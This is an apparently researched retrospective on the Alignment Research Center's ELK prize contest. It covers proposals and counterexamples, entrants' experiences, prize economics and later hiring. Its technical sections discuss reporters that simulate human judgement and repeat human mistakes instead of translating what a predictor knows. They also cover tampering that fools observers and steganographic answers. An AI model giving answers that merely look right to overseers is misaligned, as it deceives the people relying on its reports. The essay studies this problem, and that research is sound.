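Some entrants proposed hiding activations at random and training many reporters, in the hope that a few would receive enough activations to translate but too few to simulate. Suppose translation needs 1,000 particular activations and simulation needs 3. If the procedure keeps each activation with probability 0.999, a reporter receives all 1,000 about 37 per cent of the time, but receives all 3 needed for simulation 99.7 per cent of the time. Nearly every reporter that can translate can therefore also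 simulate. Keeping fewer activations soon leaves no reporter able to translate. These numbers are invented, but the example has the same structure as the Alignment Research Center's counterexample.

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately the anonymous entrant "P", won prizes for proposing to compress the predictor's state. A third model, the compressor, reduces the state to a short summary Z, which must be enough to answer a set of questions S but not enough to reconstruct the footage. In the counterexample, the compressor simulates the human. It works out how likely a person would think each possible set of answers to S is, and assigns short codes to the likely sets. The resulting summary contains only the answers, so it can't be used to reconstruct the footage, but it repeats every human mistake.

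ARC was less sure of this counterexample. In its simplest form, the compressor has to go through every possible world, and thirty yes-or-no questions already allow about a billion combinations of answers. ARC knew of shortcuts in some settings, but called it a further pessimistic assumption that they would be available. It expected a real compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate humans in others. An entrant could learn from this that removing information doesn't by itself favour truthful answers, and that some of ARC's counterexamples were weaker than others.

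### P. defends a proposal

The longest exchange under the Alignment Research Center's results was about P.'s fifth proposal, which had received an honorable mention. P. wrote that it had no known counterexample. The ARC researcher who answered appears to be Paul Christiano, since P. calls the notation in his replies "Paul's".

P. wanted to turn the reporter around. An ordinary reporter takes the predictor's activations z and a question Q and produces an answer A. P.'s model takes a question and an answer and generates the activations that would go with them. To answer a question, the owner tries each possible answer and applies Bayes' rule:

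P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A).

If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and the actual activations are four times as probable given "no" as given "yes", the model answers "no" with probability 0.8.

This approach is appealing because it might reverse the difference in computation, so that honesty requires less than dishonesty. Any model that generates the activations needs a lot of computation, whether it is honest or not. An honest generator goes straight from "there is a diamond" to the activations for a diamond. A dishonest one also has to work out which other worlds would lead a person to say "there is a diamond", including worlds with a screen in front of the camera. The penalty on computation would count against this extra work.

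Christiano first said that ARC had grouped the idea with reporters that are useful to another AI. P. replied that steganography couldn't be the problem, since the model gains nothing by making answers more informative. Christiano conceded that he had misremembered the proposal and wrote out his understanding of it step by step. He also described a failure in which the model simulates a human and fills in the remaining activations at random. P. answered with a corrected list of steps and pointed out that random activations would give a terrible loss. P. also admitted writing P(A) instead of P(A | Q) in the original document.

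Christiano still found the description too loose, because different kinds of generative model would behave completely differently. He assumed a model that produces the activations one at a time, each based on those before it. P. called this probably the worst possible choice and pointed to the first page of the proposal, which specified a conditional variational autoencoder. This kind of network generates all the activations together from a compressed code. Christiano then realised he had been looking at P.'s second submission throughout the discussion instead of the fifth.

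Christiano now agreed that the idea seemed more promising than the ones that steganography defeats, and he sketched a new counterexample. The generator might fill in the evidence of tampering before it fills in what happened to the diamond, and would then stop treating the person's answer as correct. Christiano said this was not yet a formal description and he would think about it more. P. replied that such a model would gain nothing in size or accuracy and asked for pseudocode, but later marked this comment as no longer endorsed.

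P. learned much more from this discussion than P. would have from a verdict alone. Each round exposed a choice that P. had to state exactly, and the discussion ended with a counterexample specific to the proposal. But it depended on P.'s persistence and took a good deal of Christiano's time, some of it spent on the wrong document. The discussion also casts doubt on the original judgement, because if the proposal needed a new counterexample, it may have deserved a prize. However, P. had already won a prize for other work and could have expected little more money.

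### An entrant reaches a dead end

An entrant who had won no prize asked whether researchers could train many reporters and pick out the honest one afterwards, instead of trying to make training produce an honest reporter.

One commenter replied that ARC would basically consider the problem solved if a person could look at two reporters and tell which was the direct translator, but the difficulty is in how to tell them apart. Another added that anyone who can describe the difference precisely can also use it as a regularizer, so choosing a reporter after training is mostly the same problem. A third saw one advantage in choosing afterwards: it avoids rewarding a reporter during training for hiding its dishonesty.

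The entrant's own method was to give many reporters random inputs, far from anything in the training data, and see which ones behaved alike. Training produces direct translators less often than human simulators, so reporters in small groups and outliers should be more likely to be honest.

According to the next reply, human simulators don't form one large group. There are exponentially many ways to alter a simulator so that it behaves differently on strange inputs, and each altered version has its own cluster. Among 10,000 reporters, for example, 5 might be direct translators and the rest might fall into 500 clusters of simulators, some with 5 members and some with 50. Nearly all the small clusters would then be dishonest. The reply also covered the case in which each cluster of simulators outnumbers all the translators together. Even then, the owner would have to be sure that she had found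 the smallest group and not just another rare simulator.

The entrant accepted this and called the approach "an interesting dead end". They wrote that evidence from any single feature would be too weak for anyone to collect enough of it. They concluded that every method would fail, whatever its training data, loss function or regularizer, unless the model's architecture or statistics already favoured the right answer. The thread ends with their question, "Do you agree?"

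This is good evidence that the comments could teach someone to give up an idea for the right reason. But the entrant drew a conclusion about nearly every method in the contest from a counterexample that only defeated a rule for picking out unusual reporters. ARC was still looking for regularizers that might work. The entrant might have learned as much again from a reply to that final question.

### What this kind of feedback could teach

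A written game of proposals and counterexamples is well suited to teaching precision. Scott Viteri's second submission, Viteri, in *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, opens by explaining that it is mostly a copy of his first, with highlighted changes that Mark Xu had requested by email. It proposes a function F that translates the machine's states into human ones. Starting from a machine state, one can let the machine predict the next state and then translate, or translate first and let the model of the human predict. F should make the two routes end in the same place. Viteri minimises

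Dist(s₁, s₂) + λ|U(s₁) − U(s₂)|,

where s₁ and s₂ are the human states at the end of the two routes, Dist is the distance between them, and U is how much the human values each state. The λ term makes the translation more accurate where mistakes matter more to the human.

Viteri also raises objections to his own idea. In a world with only two states, "diamond" and "no diamond", a translation that swaps them can fit just as well as the correct one. He also considers an F that maps everything to the heat death of the universe, where the human predicts that nothing will ever change, and replies that a person who then saw a sun would change her mind. He goes through all nine of ARC's counterexample features. He thinks his method should still work when no later action could reveal the tampering, but writes that he is unsure. ARC's template evidently encouraged this honesty, though Viteri may not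 have learned it from the contest, since he had commented on ELK before it began.

Beginners got the same training on a smaller scale. A newcomer who had spent an hour on the problem suggested attaching to the diamond a chip that would constantly send a signed signal. Another commenter, playing the thief, said they would detach the chip and leave it in the vault, or, if it was stuck too firmly, use a diamond cutter and take the rest of the diamond. The newcomer then suggested more chips, or chips fragile enough to break under a cutter. Readers could see why adding such patches doesn't lead to a general solution.

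The contest could not teach people to choose a research problem, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already chosen it. Xu wrote under ARC's results that ARC was unlikely to relax the problem without a fundamental reason. A commenter replied that this "locks out the most promising directions for solving it", arguing that a solution has to rely on some structure in the model, which is impossible if it must work for all models. This is a serious objection, and an entrant who agreed with it could learn more by working on a different problem, but the contest's rules gave them no reason to do so.

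Entrants also got little practice in proving things. ARC allowed them to argue that some of its nine features were impossible or inconsistent with one another, which could have led to theorems, but none of the families in the results post took this route. ARC didn't prove that the families were hopeless either. On continuity, for example, it wrote only that it had not seen or found a version that worked. Entrants learned to describe a case in which a method fails, which is useful but a different skill from showing that every method of some kind must fail.

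Experiments were missing too, and ARC's rules didn't ask for them. Viteri planned one in which neural networks of different ability would learn to predict a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, and he would then train F to translate between them. Experiments could have helped with the dispute over obfuscation, because the two sides disagreed partly about what real networks can do, which more argument in the comments couldn't settle.

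### Uneven judging and unpublished entries

Most entrants had much less to learn from than P. did. After the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that it would release summaries of the proposals and their counterexamples once the contest closed. A recipient of a retroactive prize, commenting on the first-round results, looked forward to seeing the new proposals published so that people could build on each other's ideas. ARC published summaries of families of similar proposals, which covered about 90 per cent of submissions. It said that it would not post all the entries and encouraged entrants to post their own. About 20 of the 197 proposals therefore fell outside the main families, and nobody can check most of the others against the verdicts they received.

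The verdicts were also uneven. In the results post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted to "slightly inconsistent standards between the first and second halves of the contest", many fuzzy judgement calls and, no doubt, plenty of mistakes, which it had no time to correct. For example, ARC was unsure whether to award a prize to a proposal defeated by the counterexample to reading fewer activations, which has the same structure as one in the ELK report but is not technically the same. Most such proposals had other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample, so ARC usually did not have to decide.

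ARC told entrants that failing to win was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value. One entrant, who posted as throwaway8238, similarly wrote that ARC had handled hundreds of submissions and that a lack of substantive feedback was at most a weak signal.

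## What entrants said they learned

Holden Karnofsky asked readers who tried the contest to comment on how long they had spent, how far they got and what it was like, but few did. He also linked a form for their answers but doesn't appear to have published any results from it. Most of the available accounts are comments on *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, and entrants posted a few others elsewhere.

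Ben West, then a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave one of the fullest accounts. He had done some machine learning but no technical AI safety research, and he took a week off work in late January to try the contest. He wanted to know what it was like to be a junior safety researcher, and felt he had learned most of that within three days. He wrote afterwards that roughly the first three days had been a good use of his time, but that he wasn't sure about the last one or two.

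West's proposal avoided the counterexamples to regularizers in the ELK report but failed against a very similar one. He didn't think humanity was noticeably closer to solving alignment as a result. He did become more optimistic that people could solve it, partly, he said, because he had just read some very pessimistic arguments by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Karnofsky also felt he had learned a lot before he had anything to submit. On 7 January, a week before the first round's cutoff, he wrote that after 10 to 15 hours of work he wasn't clearly on track for a prize. He expected that even if he failed, he would know what was hard about the problem, which was the main benefit he had wanted. He spent another 10 to 15 hours, much of it away from a computer and enjoyable enough to feel like leisure, and ARC valued the resulting proposals at $15,000.

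The other accounts came from people with very different backgrounds.

| Who | Background | Time spent | How far they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben West | Manager, some machine learning | About a week | A proposal that a familiar kind of counterexample defeated |
| Holden Karnofsky | Little technical education, many conversations about AI safety | 20 to 30 hours | Proposals worth $15,000 |
| Rohin Shah | Long experience in machine learning and alignment | About 6 hours | A rough proposal and a counterexample to it |
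| Machine-learning engineer | About 7 years' experience, some exposure to AI safety | 2 hours | Two strategies, no counterexamples |
| Chris Maloof | Software engineer, about 15 years' experience | 8 hours, with more planned | Still looking for an idea |
| throwaway8238 | Exploiting weaknesses in complex technical systems, no AI safety | Perhaps 100 hours | A proposal that received a few short comments |

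### The reading was the hard part

Shah didn't feel he had used his background much during the hour he spent inventing a proposal, but he had relied on it heavily to understand the ELK report and to find the counterexample. Christiano then had to clarify the proposal a good deal. If Shah was right, newcomers were at less of a disadvantage in coming up with ideas than in understanding the report and seeing why their ideas failed.

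Maloof's experience fits this. His jobs had involved no machine learning apart from occasional statistics, and he remembered a little about neural networks and Bayes nets from his studies 20 years earlier. He followed the first part of the report easily and much of the rest with difficulty. He found this encouraging and planned to take a day off so that he could spend about 20 hours on it in total. He doubted he would come up with anything new in that time, but thought refreshing his machine learning was worthwhile in itself. He didn't post a later comment about how it went.

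The reader who had asked for a live class got stuck at the same point. Karnofsky's summary had made them feel, for the first time, that they might be able to contribute to alignment. Then they tried ARC's examples and counterexamples and met more and more unfamiliar concepts. They couldn't tell whether they were a poor fit for the contest or just needed to persist, and this made them reluctant to spend the time to find out.

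The timetable discouraged another potential entrant. ARC had at first planned to judge entries until the end of January and warned that it might stop earlier if it received many. This person could only work on the problem in pieces over a couple of weeks and feared the contest would close before they submitted anything. They said Karnofsky's endorsement probably made an early end more likely.

People who gave up had little reason to write about it, so the record contains little closer to an account of failure than these two comments. Many more readers may have opened the report, understood little of it and stopped reading. The accounts above therefore probably make the contest look more instructive than it was for a typical reader.

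### What a prize cost in hours

Several people wanted to know how much time to set aside before they started. The most detailed answer was Ajeya Cotra's estimate of 20 hours for an even chance at $5,000. She allowed about 10 hours to read the report and ask questions until she had the seed of an idea, and another 10 to turn the seed into an algorithm with a counterexample. If H is the number of hours and p the chance of winning, then

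hours per prize = H/p = 20/0.5 = 40,

which is where the figure of $125 an hour comes from.

The estimate was for an entrant like her. She called herself "semi-technical". She had studied computer science and done well, but now mainly wrote for a living and could do the algorithms problems of her student days only slowly and painfully. However, she had written an explanation of Christiano's research four years earlier and had thought about alignment a lot over the past year. She had also never tested the estimate. As a co-author of the report, she found her seed in under 30 minutes and was too busy to develop it.

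The result depends heavily on p. An entrant whose chance matched the 16 per cent of proposals that won a prize would need an average of 20/0.16 = 125 hours per prize, and could expect to earn $40 an hour at the minimum award or about $62 at the average award of $7,800. Even 16 per cent may be too high for a beginner, since it includes proposals by experienced researchers and leaves out everyone who read the report but never submitted.

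The figure of 40 hours also assumes that an entrant who fails has to start again from nothing. In fact she has already read the report. If every further 10 hours gave her a fresh 50 per cent chance, she would need only

10 + 10/0.5 = 30 hours

on average. But after two or three failures she should suspect that her chance was never 50 per cent.

West judged his own week against Cotra's estimate, which he took to mean that she would need a full week on average. He assumed that he was substantially less qualified than she was. Looking back, he thought he would have given himself about a one in three chance of getting as far as he did, so he was fairly happy with the result. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) didn't list him among the prizewinners, but he may have received an honorable mention, since ARC didn't name those recipients.

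### Knowing the game and knowing the problem

One entrant, who had moved to Berkeley shortly before the contest to learn about AI safety, wrote a longer assessment some months after it ended. They said they got most of the value from seeing ARC use its builder-breaker method. Having to explain why a training strategy might produce the human simulator also taught them why alignment is difficult in a way that reading about it had not.

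Entrants gave the people around them some of the credit for what they learned. ELK was one of the main topics of conversation among people working on AI safety in Berkeley that January and February. They exchanged training strategies over meals and held weekend retreats on the problem. One entrant invited a friend from another city to work on ELK, and she ended up moving to Berkeley to train in technical AI safety. Someone entering alone from elsewhere had the same report and could email questions to the same address, but didn't have these people to talk to.

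The same entrant complained that the ELK report was like a paper with no introduction or discussion, and recalled that many people were confused about how ELK fitted into a larger plan. People asked whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, how anyone could have built such a powerful predictor without it already having overpowered humanity, and whether the reporter would also need aligning if it had to be superintelligent too. Christiano addressed some of these questions in later comments, but an entrant could learn to propose and break regularizers without knowing what a solution would be for.

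ARC's worst-case standard didn't persuade this entrant either. They would have preferred to rank proposals by how much each was likely to reduce the risk. They also suspected that having so many people think about one problem in the same way had left less room for independent ideas. These objections suggest that the entrant had understood ARC's method.

An entrant's feeling of understanding is less reliable evidence of learning. The entrant who posted as throwaway8238 had no experience in AI safety and wanted to see where they would stand after 100 hours of thinking about it, partly because they were considering a career change. They told ARC that they had fully understood the report, but they had also lost track of which assumptions they were allowed to make. Although they felt inclined to give up, they simplified the vault example to a problem with two variables.

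| What is in the vault | Can people see a diamond? | Is it a fake? | Wanted answer to "Is there a diamond?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diamond | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fake diamond | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nothing | No | Either | No |

People who label the training data can see only the first variable, so they must give the real diamond and the fake the same label. No set of labels can therefore teach the AI to give different answers for the two. The entrant concluded that even this simplified problem could not be solved without dropping one of its central assumptions.

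ARC commented briefly on the entrant's experience of the contest but not on the argument, so the entrant posted the whole proposal online and asked what was wrong with it. One reader answered that the simplification had removed everything that might make ELK solvable. The original problem has simple events that people can follow and complicated ones that they can't, and the hope is to find a method that carries over from the simple events to the complicated ones, but the reader saw nothing to carry over in a version with two yes-or-no variables. The entrant replied that this was the point, because they wanted to show that some assumption had to be dropped. Another reader had thought that was already obvious, and that the real challenge was to find an interesting assumption to relax. This reader also objected that the entrant had started with probabilities in a contest about the worst case.

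The entrant accepted that they had made some mistakes and said they were glad to have done the work. They learned something, but most of the correction came from strangers after the contest. The entrant had reported full understanding, and that report alone would not have shown that anything was missing.

The entrant who ended in "an interesting dead end" under ARC's results provides better evidence, because they revised their views in public. They had heard about the contest on Robert Miles's AI safety YouTube channel only days before entering. They believed they had no relevant qualifications and expected ARC to reject their proposal, so they decided to treat what they learned as their prize. They first argued that no setup could guarantee an honest reporter, because many different ways of reading the predictor's state would fit the training data equally well. After another commenter pointed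 out that a setup could build in a preference for one kind of reporter, they narrowed their claim to black-box reporters. They then found that Christiano had already written about learning such a preference from data. By 18 February they had posted a summary of the claims they still held and asked readers to tell them how wrong it was.

### How many were newcomers

Six of the people described above were new or nearly new to alignment research: West, Maloof, throwaway8238, the reader who wanted a class, the entrant who had moved to Berkeley and the one who came from YouTube. But Karnofsky wrote his post to attract people without a background in alignment, so many of his commenters were likely to be newcomers.

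The prizewinners look more experienced. The Alignment Research Center listed 32 people, counting Karnofsky and the anonymous "P", but gave no affiliations. At least seven were not newcomers. Karnofsky sat on ARC's board, and John Maxwell and Ramana Kumar had both proposed ideas for ELK before the contest. Kumar entered with Victoria Krakovna and Vikrant Varma, and all three worked at the AI company DeepMind. Abram Demski was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, and Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI. So at most 25 of the 32, or 78 per cent, were newcomers. The true share is probably lower, because these seven are the easiest to identify.

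The list is much weaker evidence about everyone else who entered. As an invented example, suppose 80 newcomers and 20 experienced researchers enter, and 10 per cent of the newcomers and 60 per cent of the researchers win. Newcomers would then be 8 of the 20 winners, or 40 per cent, despite being 80 per cent of the entrants. ARC published no breakdown of entrants' backgrounds that would show whether the real contest was similar.

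At least one awardee was new to LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion took place. This person had been on the forum for about a month and hadn't expected an award. They wrote that the award made them want to try harder at ELK, though they may already have known a good deal about AI.

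## Where the awardees went and whom ARC hired

In December 2021 ARC had two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. By June 2023 its permanent theory team consisted of those two and Jacob Hilton, who had won two awards in the contest's first round and later became ARC's executive director. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky had described the contest as mostly a search for people ARC might hire, and by that standard it looks like a success.

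But Hilton already worked on similar problems at OpenAI, where Christiano had run a team until 2021, so he might have joined ARC without the contest. He is also only one of at least 35 people ARC paid.

### The people ARC paid

The Alignment Research Center listed 32 people in its results post, but the list doesn't quite match the people who received money. It includes Karnofsky, who was ineligible. It omits Scott Viteri and Holly Mandel, who won money in the first round, and David Dalrymple and Yonadav Shavit, who received only retroactive prizes. Removing Karnofsky and adding these four gives 35 awardees, one of them anonymous ("P").

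A few prizewinners may be missing. The list has 27 entries, excluding Karnofsky and counting each team once. Viteri's award and the one Hilton shared with Mandel bring the total to 29, but ARC counted 32 prizes. People already on the list may have won the other three, or ARC may have left out some winners whose ideas didn't fit its main families. ARC also didn't name the people behind its 24 honorable mentions, although P. turned out to be one of them. The number of awardees is therefore between 35 and about 60.

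These gaps could distort any study of the awardees' careers. A newcomer with one good idea but no answer to steganography could have won at most an honorable mention. The unnamed awardees may therefore include many of the people whose plans the contest was most likely to change.

| Before the contest | Awardees | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on alignment or at a leading AI company | Beth Barnes, Abram Demski, Jacob Hilton, Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar, Vikrant Varma | 6 |
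| Had already suggested or discussed ideas for ELK | David Dalrymple, John Maxwell, Yonadav Shavit, Scott Viteri | 4 |
| ARC gave only a name | Sam Marks, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Maria Shakhova, Holly Mandel and 20 others | 24 |

The first six already knew about the field before the contest, though it could still have led them to change employers or research topics. The next four had found ELK before there was a contest prize to win. A retroactive prize can't have caused the idea it rewarded, but it may have encouraged the recipient to develop another. Of the four people who received retroactive prizes, Kumar and Maxwell went on to win a prize in the contest itself. The money may have motivated them, or they might have kept thinking about ELK anyway.

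That leaves 24 of the 34 named awardees, or 71 per cent, who could have come into alignment through the contest. This is an upper limit, because some of them may already have worked in the field.

### Jacob Hilton

Of the awardees, Hilton has the easiest path to ARC to follow. He trained as a pure mathematician and has a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. MATS, where Hilton has been a mentor, pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. Before ARC he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with its size and training.

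Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same weakness as the SmartVault. It trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, and people may prefer an output that only looks good. So Hilton probably understood much of the ELK problem from his job before he read ARC's report.

In the first round he won $10,000 for his own proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel. If they split the joint award equally, he received $12,500 in total. ARC later listed him among the people who suggested penalizing a reporter for depending on too much of the predictor.

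On 17 January 2022, three days after the first round's cutoff, Hilton posted *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* on LessWrong. (LMs are language models, and AGI is artificial general intelligence.) His only earlier post there was a 2017 piece on algorithmic probability. Between January 2022 and October 2024 he published eleven posts, mostly about alignment.

He had almost certainly been thinking about the honesty of language models since before the contest began. That was the subject of his January post, which takes about 13 minutes to read, and it was close to his work at OpenAI. The contest may have encouraged him to write in public, but it can hardly have introduced him to the topic, even if the dates alone might suggest that it turned a mathematician into an alignment researcher.

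He also didn't leave OpenAI straight away. In March he posted a request for research on evaluating whether a model's statements are factually accurate. In July he shared a deep-learning curriculum for people interested in aligning large language models, and in August he asked how much data alignment would need in the long run. He still worked at OpenAI on 25 August, when he published a post on common misconceptions about the company.

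On 12 June 2023, he, Christiano and Xu published *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, which includes him among the permanent members of the theory team. He therefore took the permanent job more than seven months, but no more than about seventeen months, after the first-round cutoff.

ARC had hoped to hire one or two researchers in early 2022. If it had recruited Hilton directly because of his proposals, he would most likely have moved sooner. The delay does not rule out a direct link, however, because people often take months to leave a job and he may have visited ARC first.

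Hilton later led ARC. MATS lists him as a researcher and executive director, but that biography is out of date. Christiano now describes himself as ARC's executive director, and ARC's newest team page lists him in that role and Hilton as a full-time researcher. Hilton probably ran ARC while Christiano worked for the US government as technical lead of the US AI Safety Institute and then of its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

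The contest most plausibly strengthened an interest, and perhaps an acquaintance, that Hilton already had, and made his move to ARC somewhat more likely. It gave Christiano and Xu at least two samples of how he thought about their own problem, which few job applicants can offer, and it gave Hilton a chance to find out whether he liked the work. But he and Christiano may well have known each other already. The OpenAI Foundation says Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and credits him with foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Hilton also worked on there. Neither MATS's biography of Hilton nor the June 2023 hiring post connects his job with the contest.

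### Whom else ARC hired

At least one other prizewinner worked at ARC. Beth Barnes, who shared a prize with Nate Thomas for a proposal to train a sequence of reporters, led ARC's evaluations team, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The team became a separate organisation called METR, as ARC noted in a later job notice, *Researcher (expression of interest)*. Barnes had already worked with Christiano at OpenAI on using debates between AI systems to help people judge their answers, so ARC did not need a contest to find her.

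The theory team has remained small, although ARC had hoped "to grow significantly over the next few years", according to the Effective Altruism Forum copy of its first job notice, *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers*. ARC had three permanent theory researchers in June 2023 and four permanent team members when it published the later notice. The newest team page lists Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer as its five full-time researchers, and no longer includes Xu.

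Lecomte, Wu and Winer are not among the named prizewinners, and neither are Eric Neyman and George Robinson, who were on the theory team earlier. ARC therefore didn't keep filling its theory team from the top of its prize list. The contest may still have influenced these five, since any of them could have received an honorable mention, entered without winning or read the ELK report.

The contest looks more or less effective depending on which way one counts. Of the four current researchers who joined after ARC's founding, one had won a prize, so

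P(prizewinner | current ARC researcher other than the founder) = 1/4 = 25 per cent.

Of the 34 named awardees, at least two later worked at ARC, so

P(worked at ARC | named awardee) ≥ 2/34 ≈ 6 per cent.

Both figures are correct. ARC is so small that a single hire makes up a large share of its team, and Hilton alone was a third of the permanent theory staff in 2023. But even an entrant who won a prize was unlikely to get a job there. ARC had only a few jobs to give, so most awardees who went into alignment would have had to work for someone else.

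### How ARC recruited later

ARC's research changed soon after the contest, and this changed whom it wanted to hire. By June 2023 the theory team had spent about a year on formal heuristic arguments, which are meant to explain a neural network's behaviour in a form a computer can check, but without the certainty of a proof. The team kept running into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and wanted people who could solve them.

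| | Early 2022 | June 2023 | Later notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent team | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Candidates it most wanted | People excited by ELK proposals and counterexamples | People with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science | The same, or people with some theory and some practical machine learning |
| Early test | Two-hour remote interview | Three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer-science puzzles | The same for theorists |
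| Longer trial | Where possible | Visit of one to three months | Visit of one to three months |
| Visitors ARC expected to keep | No figure | About half | A third to a half |

ARC remained open to people with no research record or alignment experience. It still suggested that candidates try its open problems to see whether they could contribute, much as it had pointed people to the ELK report in 2021. By 2023, however, the examples included completing matrices (filling in missing entries in a table of numbers) and repairing a method for estimating how randomness passes through a network. An entrant who was good at inventing human simulators might not have enjoyed either problem.

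The puzzle test was probably much easier to mark than an ELK proposal, since a puzzle usually has a right answer. In the 2023 post, ARC said its matrix completion problems were more appropriate for prizes because they were unusually difficult, self-contained and well-posed. ELK was also difficult, but it was much less well-posed.

ARC learned the most about candidates from visits, which it used to find out whether someone suited a full-time job. It expected to hire without a visit only when a candidate had a research record that was easy to assess. Hilton's work at OpenAI might have qualified. A ten-week visit at 40 hours a week would give the visitor 400 hours on ARC's problems, about 13 times the 30 hours that Xu had suggested for a newcomer's attempt at ELK. Researchers on the team typically checked in with an adviser often, for example twice a week, which would make 20 conversations over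 such a visit, while most contest entrants got a short email at best.

This kind of trial takes a lot of time. ARC expected to keep between a third and a half of its visitors, so each person it kept would require an average of two to three visitors and 20 to 30 weeks of their combined time, plus the hours that ARC's own researchers spent with them. The actual rates may have been different. A contest can't replace such a trial, but it could help ARC decide whom to invite.

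Timing also limited what the contest could do for ARC's hiring. ARC paused recruitment in January 2024, expecting to reopen in the second half of the year, and paused again in April 2025 until about August. A student who won a prize in 2022 and graduated in 2024 could easily have found no open position, even if ARC had liked the proposal.

Personal contact was another route to ARC. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is a physicist's account of a two-week visit in late 2025. The physicist met Mike Winer at a workshop on AI and physics in New York and found that they knew some of the same people. Winer was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and already had an official affiliation with ARC. He later gave a talk at Yale about his ARC work and invited the physicist to visit. ARC's researchers gave the physicist small projects suited to a background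 in statistical physics.

The physicist had known about ARC since its founding and understood the idea of ELK, but had found it hard to turn into experiments and had stopped following technical AI safety closely after 2022. The account doesn't mention the prize, but ELK had given the physicist some idea of what ARC did before anyone suggested a visit. The contest may similarly have helped ARC's later recruitment by making its research known to people who never entered, an effect that wouldn't show up in a list of awardees.

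ARC's office may have helped too. It is in Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley. The physicist heard that 15 to 20 AI safety organisations had desks there, and a researcher who works for one of them can meet ARC's staff at lunch. Hilton's mentoring at MATS also lets ARC see how a newcomer works before either side has to consider a job.

### Why a career after a prize proves little

Suppose 20 of the 34 named awardees were working in alignment a few years later (the 20 is an invented number). Some of them might have ended up there without the contest, because ARC gave prizes to people who were good at alignment problems and willing to spend a week or so of unpaid time on one, and such people were already more likely than most to work in the field. If 16 of the 20 would have done so anyway, the contest changed four careers, and crediting it with all 20 would overstate its effect fivefold.

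The same reasoning applies to one person. Let p₁ be the chance that someone like Hilton joins ARC by mid-2023 when there is a contest, and p₀ the chance when there isn't. If the contest never puts anyone off, then among the people who do join, the share who joined because of it is

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁.

If p₁ is 10 per cent and p₀ is 7 per cent, the share is 30 per cent. The contest would then have raised the chance of joining by nearly half, but most of the people who joined would have done so without it. The real values are unknown, though p₀ was probably not negligible for a researcher who already worked on alignment at OpenAI.

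Some entrants were already heading towards alignment research. One had moved to Berkeley to learn about the field, and another, throwaway8238, was considering a career change. If either later became an alignment researcher, the contest might have helped, but so might whatever first interested them in the field.

Several other efforts to bring people into AI safety were growing in early 2022, and the field offered few concrete problems that a beginner could pick up. The ELK report might have attracted people even without prize money. The entrant who had moved to Berkeley guessed that at least 100 people engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. If 500 is right, the 35 known awardees were 7 per cent of them, and most of the careers that ELK influenced could belong to people who won nothing.

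The best individual case of influence is the friend whom this entrant invited to Berkeley to work on ELK, and it doesn't depend on an award. She later became a research resident at the AI company Anthropic, where she studied ways to oversee the reasoning that models write out. The entrant didn't know when she would otherwise have had a chance to come to Berkeley, and guessed that ELK had sped up her career considerably. The invitation is at least a specific step that might not have happened otherwise. But this account comes from the person who invited her, who might overrate the invitation's importance. The friend might also have reached the same job a year or two later by another route, in which case the benefit would be those extra years of work rather than a whole career.

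### What evidence would settle it

Statements from the time would help, especially those people made before they knew how things would turn out. If an entrant had written in December 2021 that she planned to stay in physics, and in March 2022 that working on ELK had persuaded her to apply for alignment jobs, the contest would deserve much of the credit. Someone looking back years later may remember the contest as a turning point because that makes a good story. The awardee who wrote under the Alignment Research Center's announcement that the money made them want to try harder at ELK left the right kind of statement, but it concerned their immediate plans, not their career.

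ARC's hiring records could settle how much the contest mattered in Hilton's hiring. If he first applied in response to the December 2021 notice, he was interested before the contest began. If Christiano or Xu first wrote to him about a job after reading his proposals, the contest probably mattered a great deal. Notes from the hiring decision could also show whether his proposals changed anyone's opinion of him or confirmed it.

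A researcher could learn about entrants in general by comparing those who narrowly won a prize with those who narrowly missed one. Under ARC's rules, the dividing line fell between a prize and an honorable mention, and entrants just above and just below it probably had similar ability and interest. ARC's inconsistent judging would help, because the more luck decided who won, the more the comparison would resemble an experiment. The researcher would need to compare entrants within each half of the contest, since ARC admitted that its standards had shifted between the halves.

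The numbers are too small for a precise answer, though. Treat the 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions as going to 56 different people. Suppose that 19 of the 32 later work in alignment (59 per cent) and 11 of the 24 do (46 per cent). The difference is about 14 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.59 × 0.41/32 + 0.46 × 0.54/24) ≈ 0.13.

A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −13 to +40 points, so the data are consistent with the prize having greatly helped careers or slightly harmed them. A study would need about 170 people in each group to detect a 15-point difference reliably, but the whole contest produced only 197 proposals.

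Even a perfect comparison of this kind would only measure the effect of winning. People who narrowly missed a prize had also read the report, invented a strategy and perhaps seen how it failed. If the contest influenced people mainly through that work, it would have influenced winners and near-winners equally, and the comparison would show almost no difference between them even though the contest had an effect.

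To measure the effect of the contest as a whole, one needs people who could have entered but didn't, and chance has to decide who is who. An organiser could list 200 suitable people and send a personal invitation to 100 of them at random. Suppose that 30 of the invited people enter and 5 of the others do, and that some years later 12 of the invited people and 9 of the others work in alignment. If the invitation matters only because it leads people to enter, the effect for each extra entrant is

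(12 − 9)/(30 − 5) = 12 per cent.

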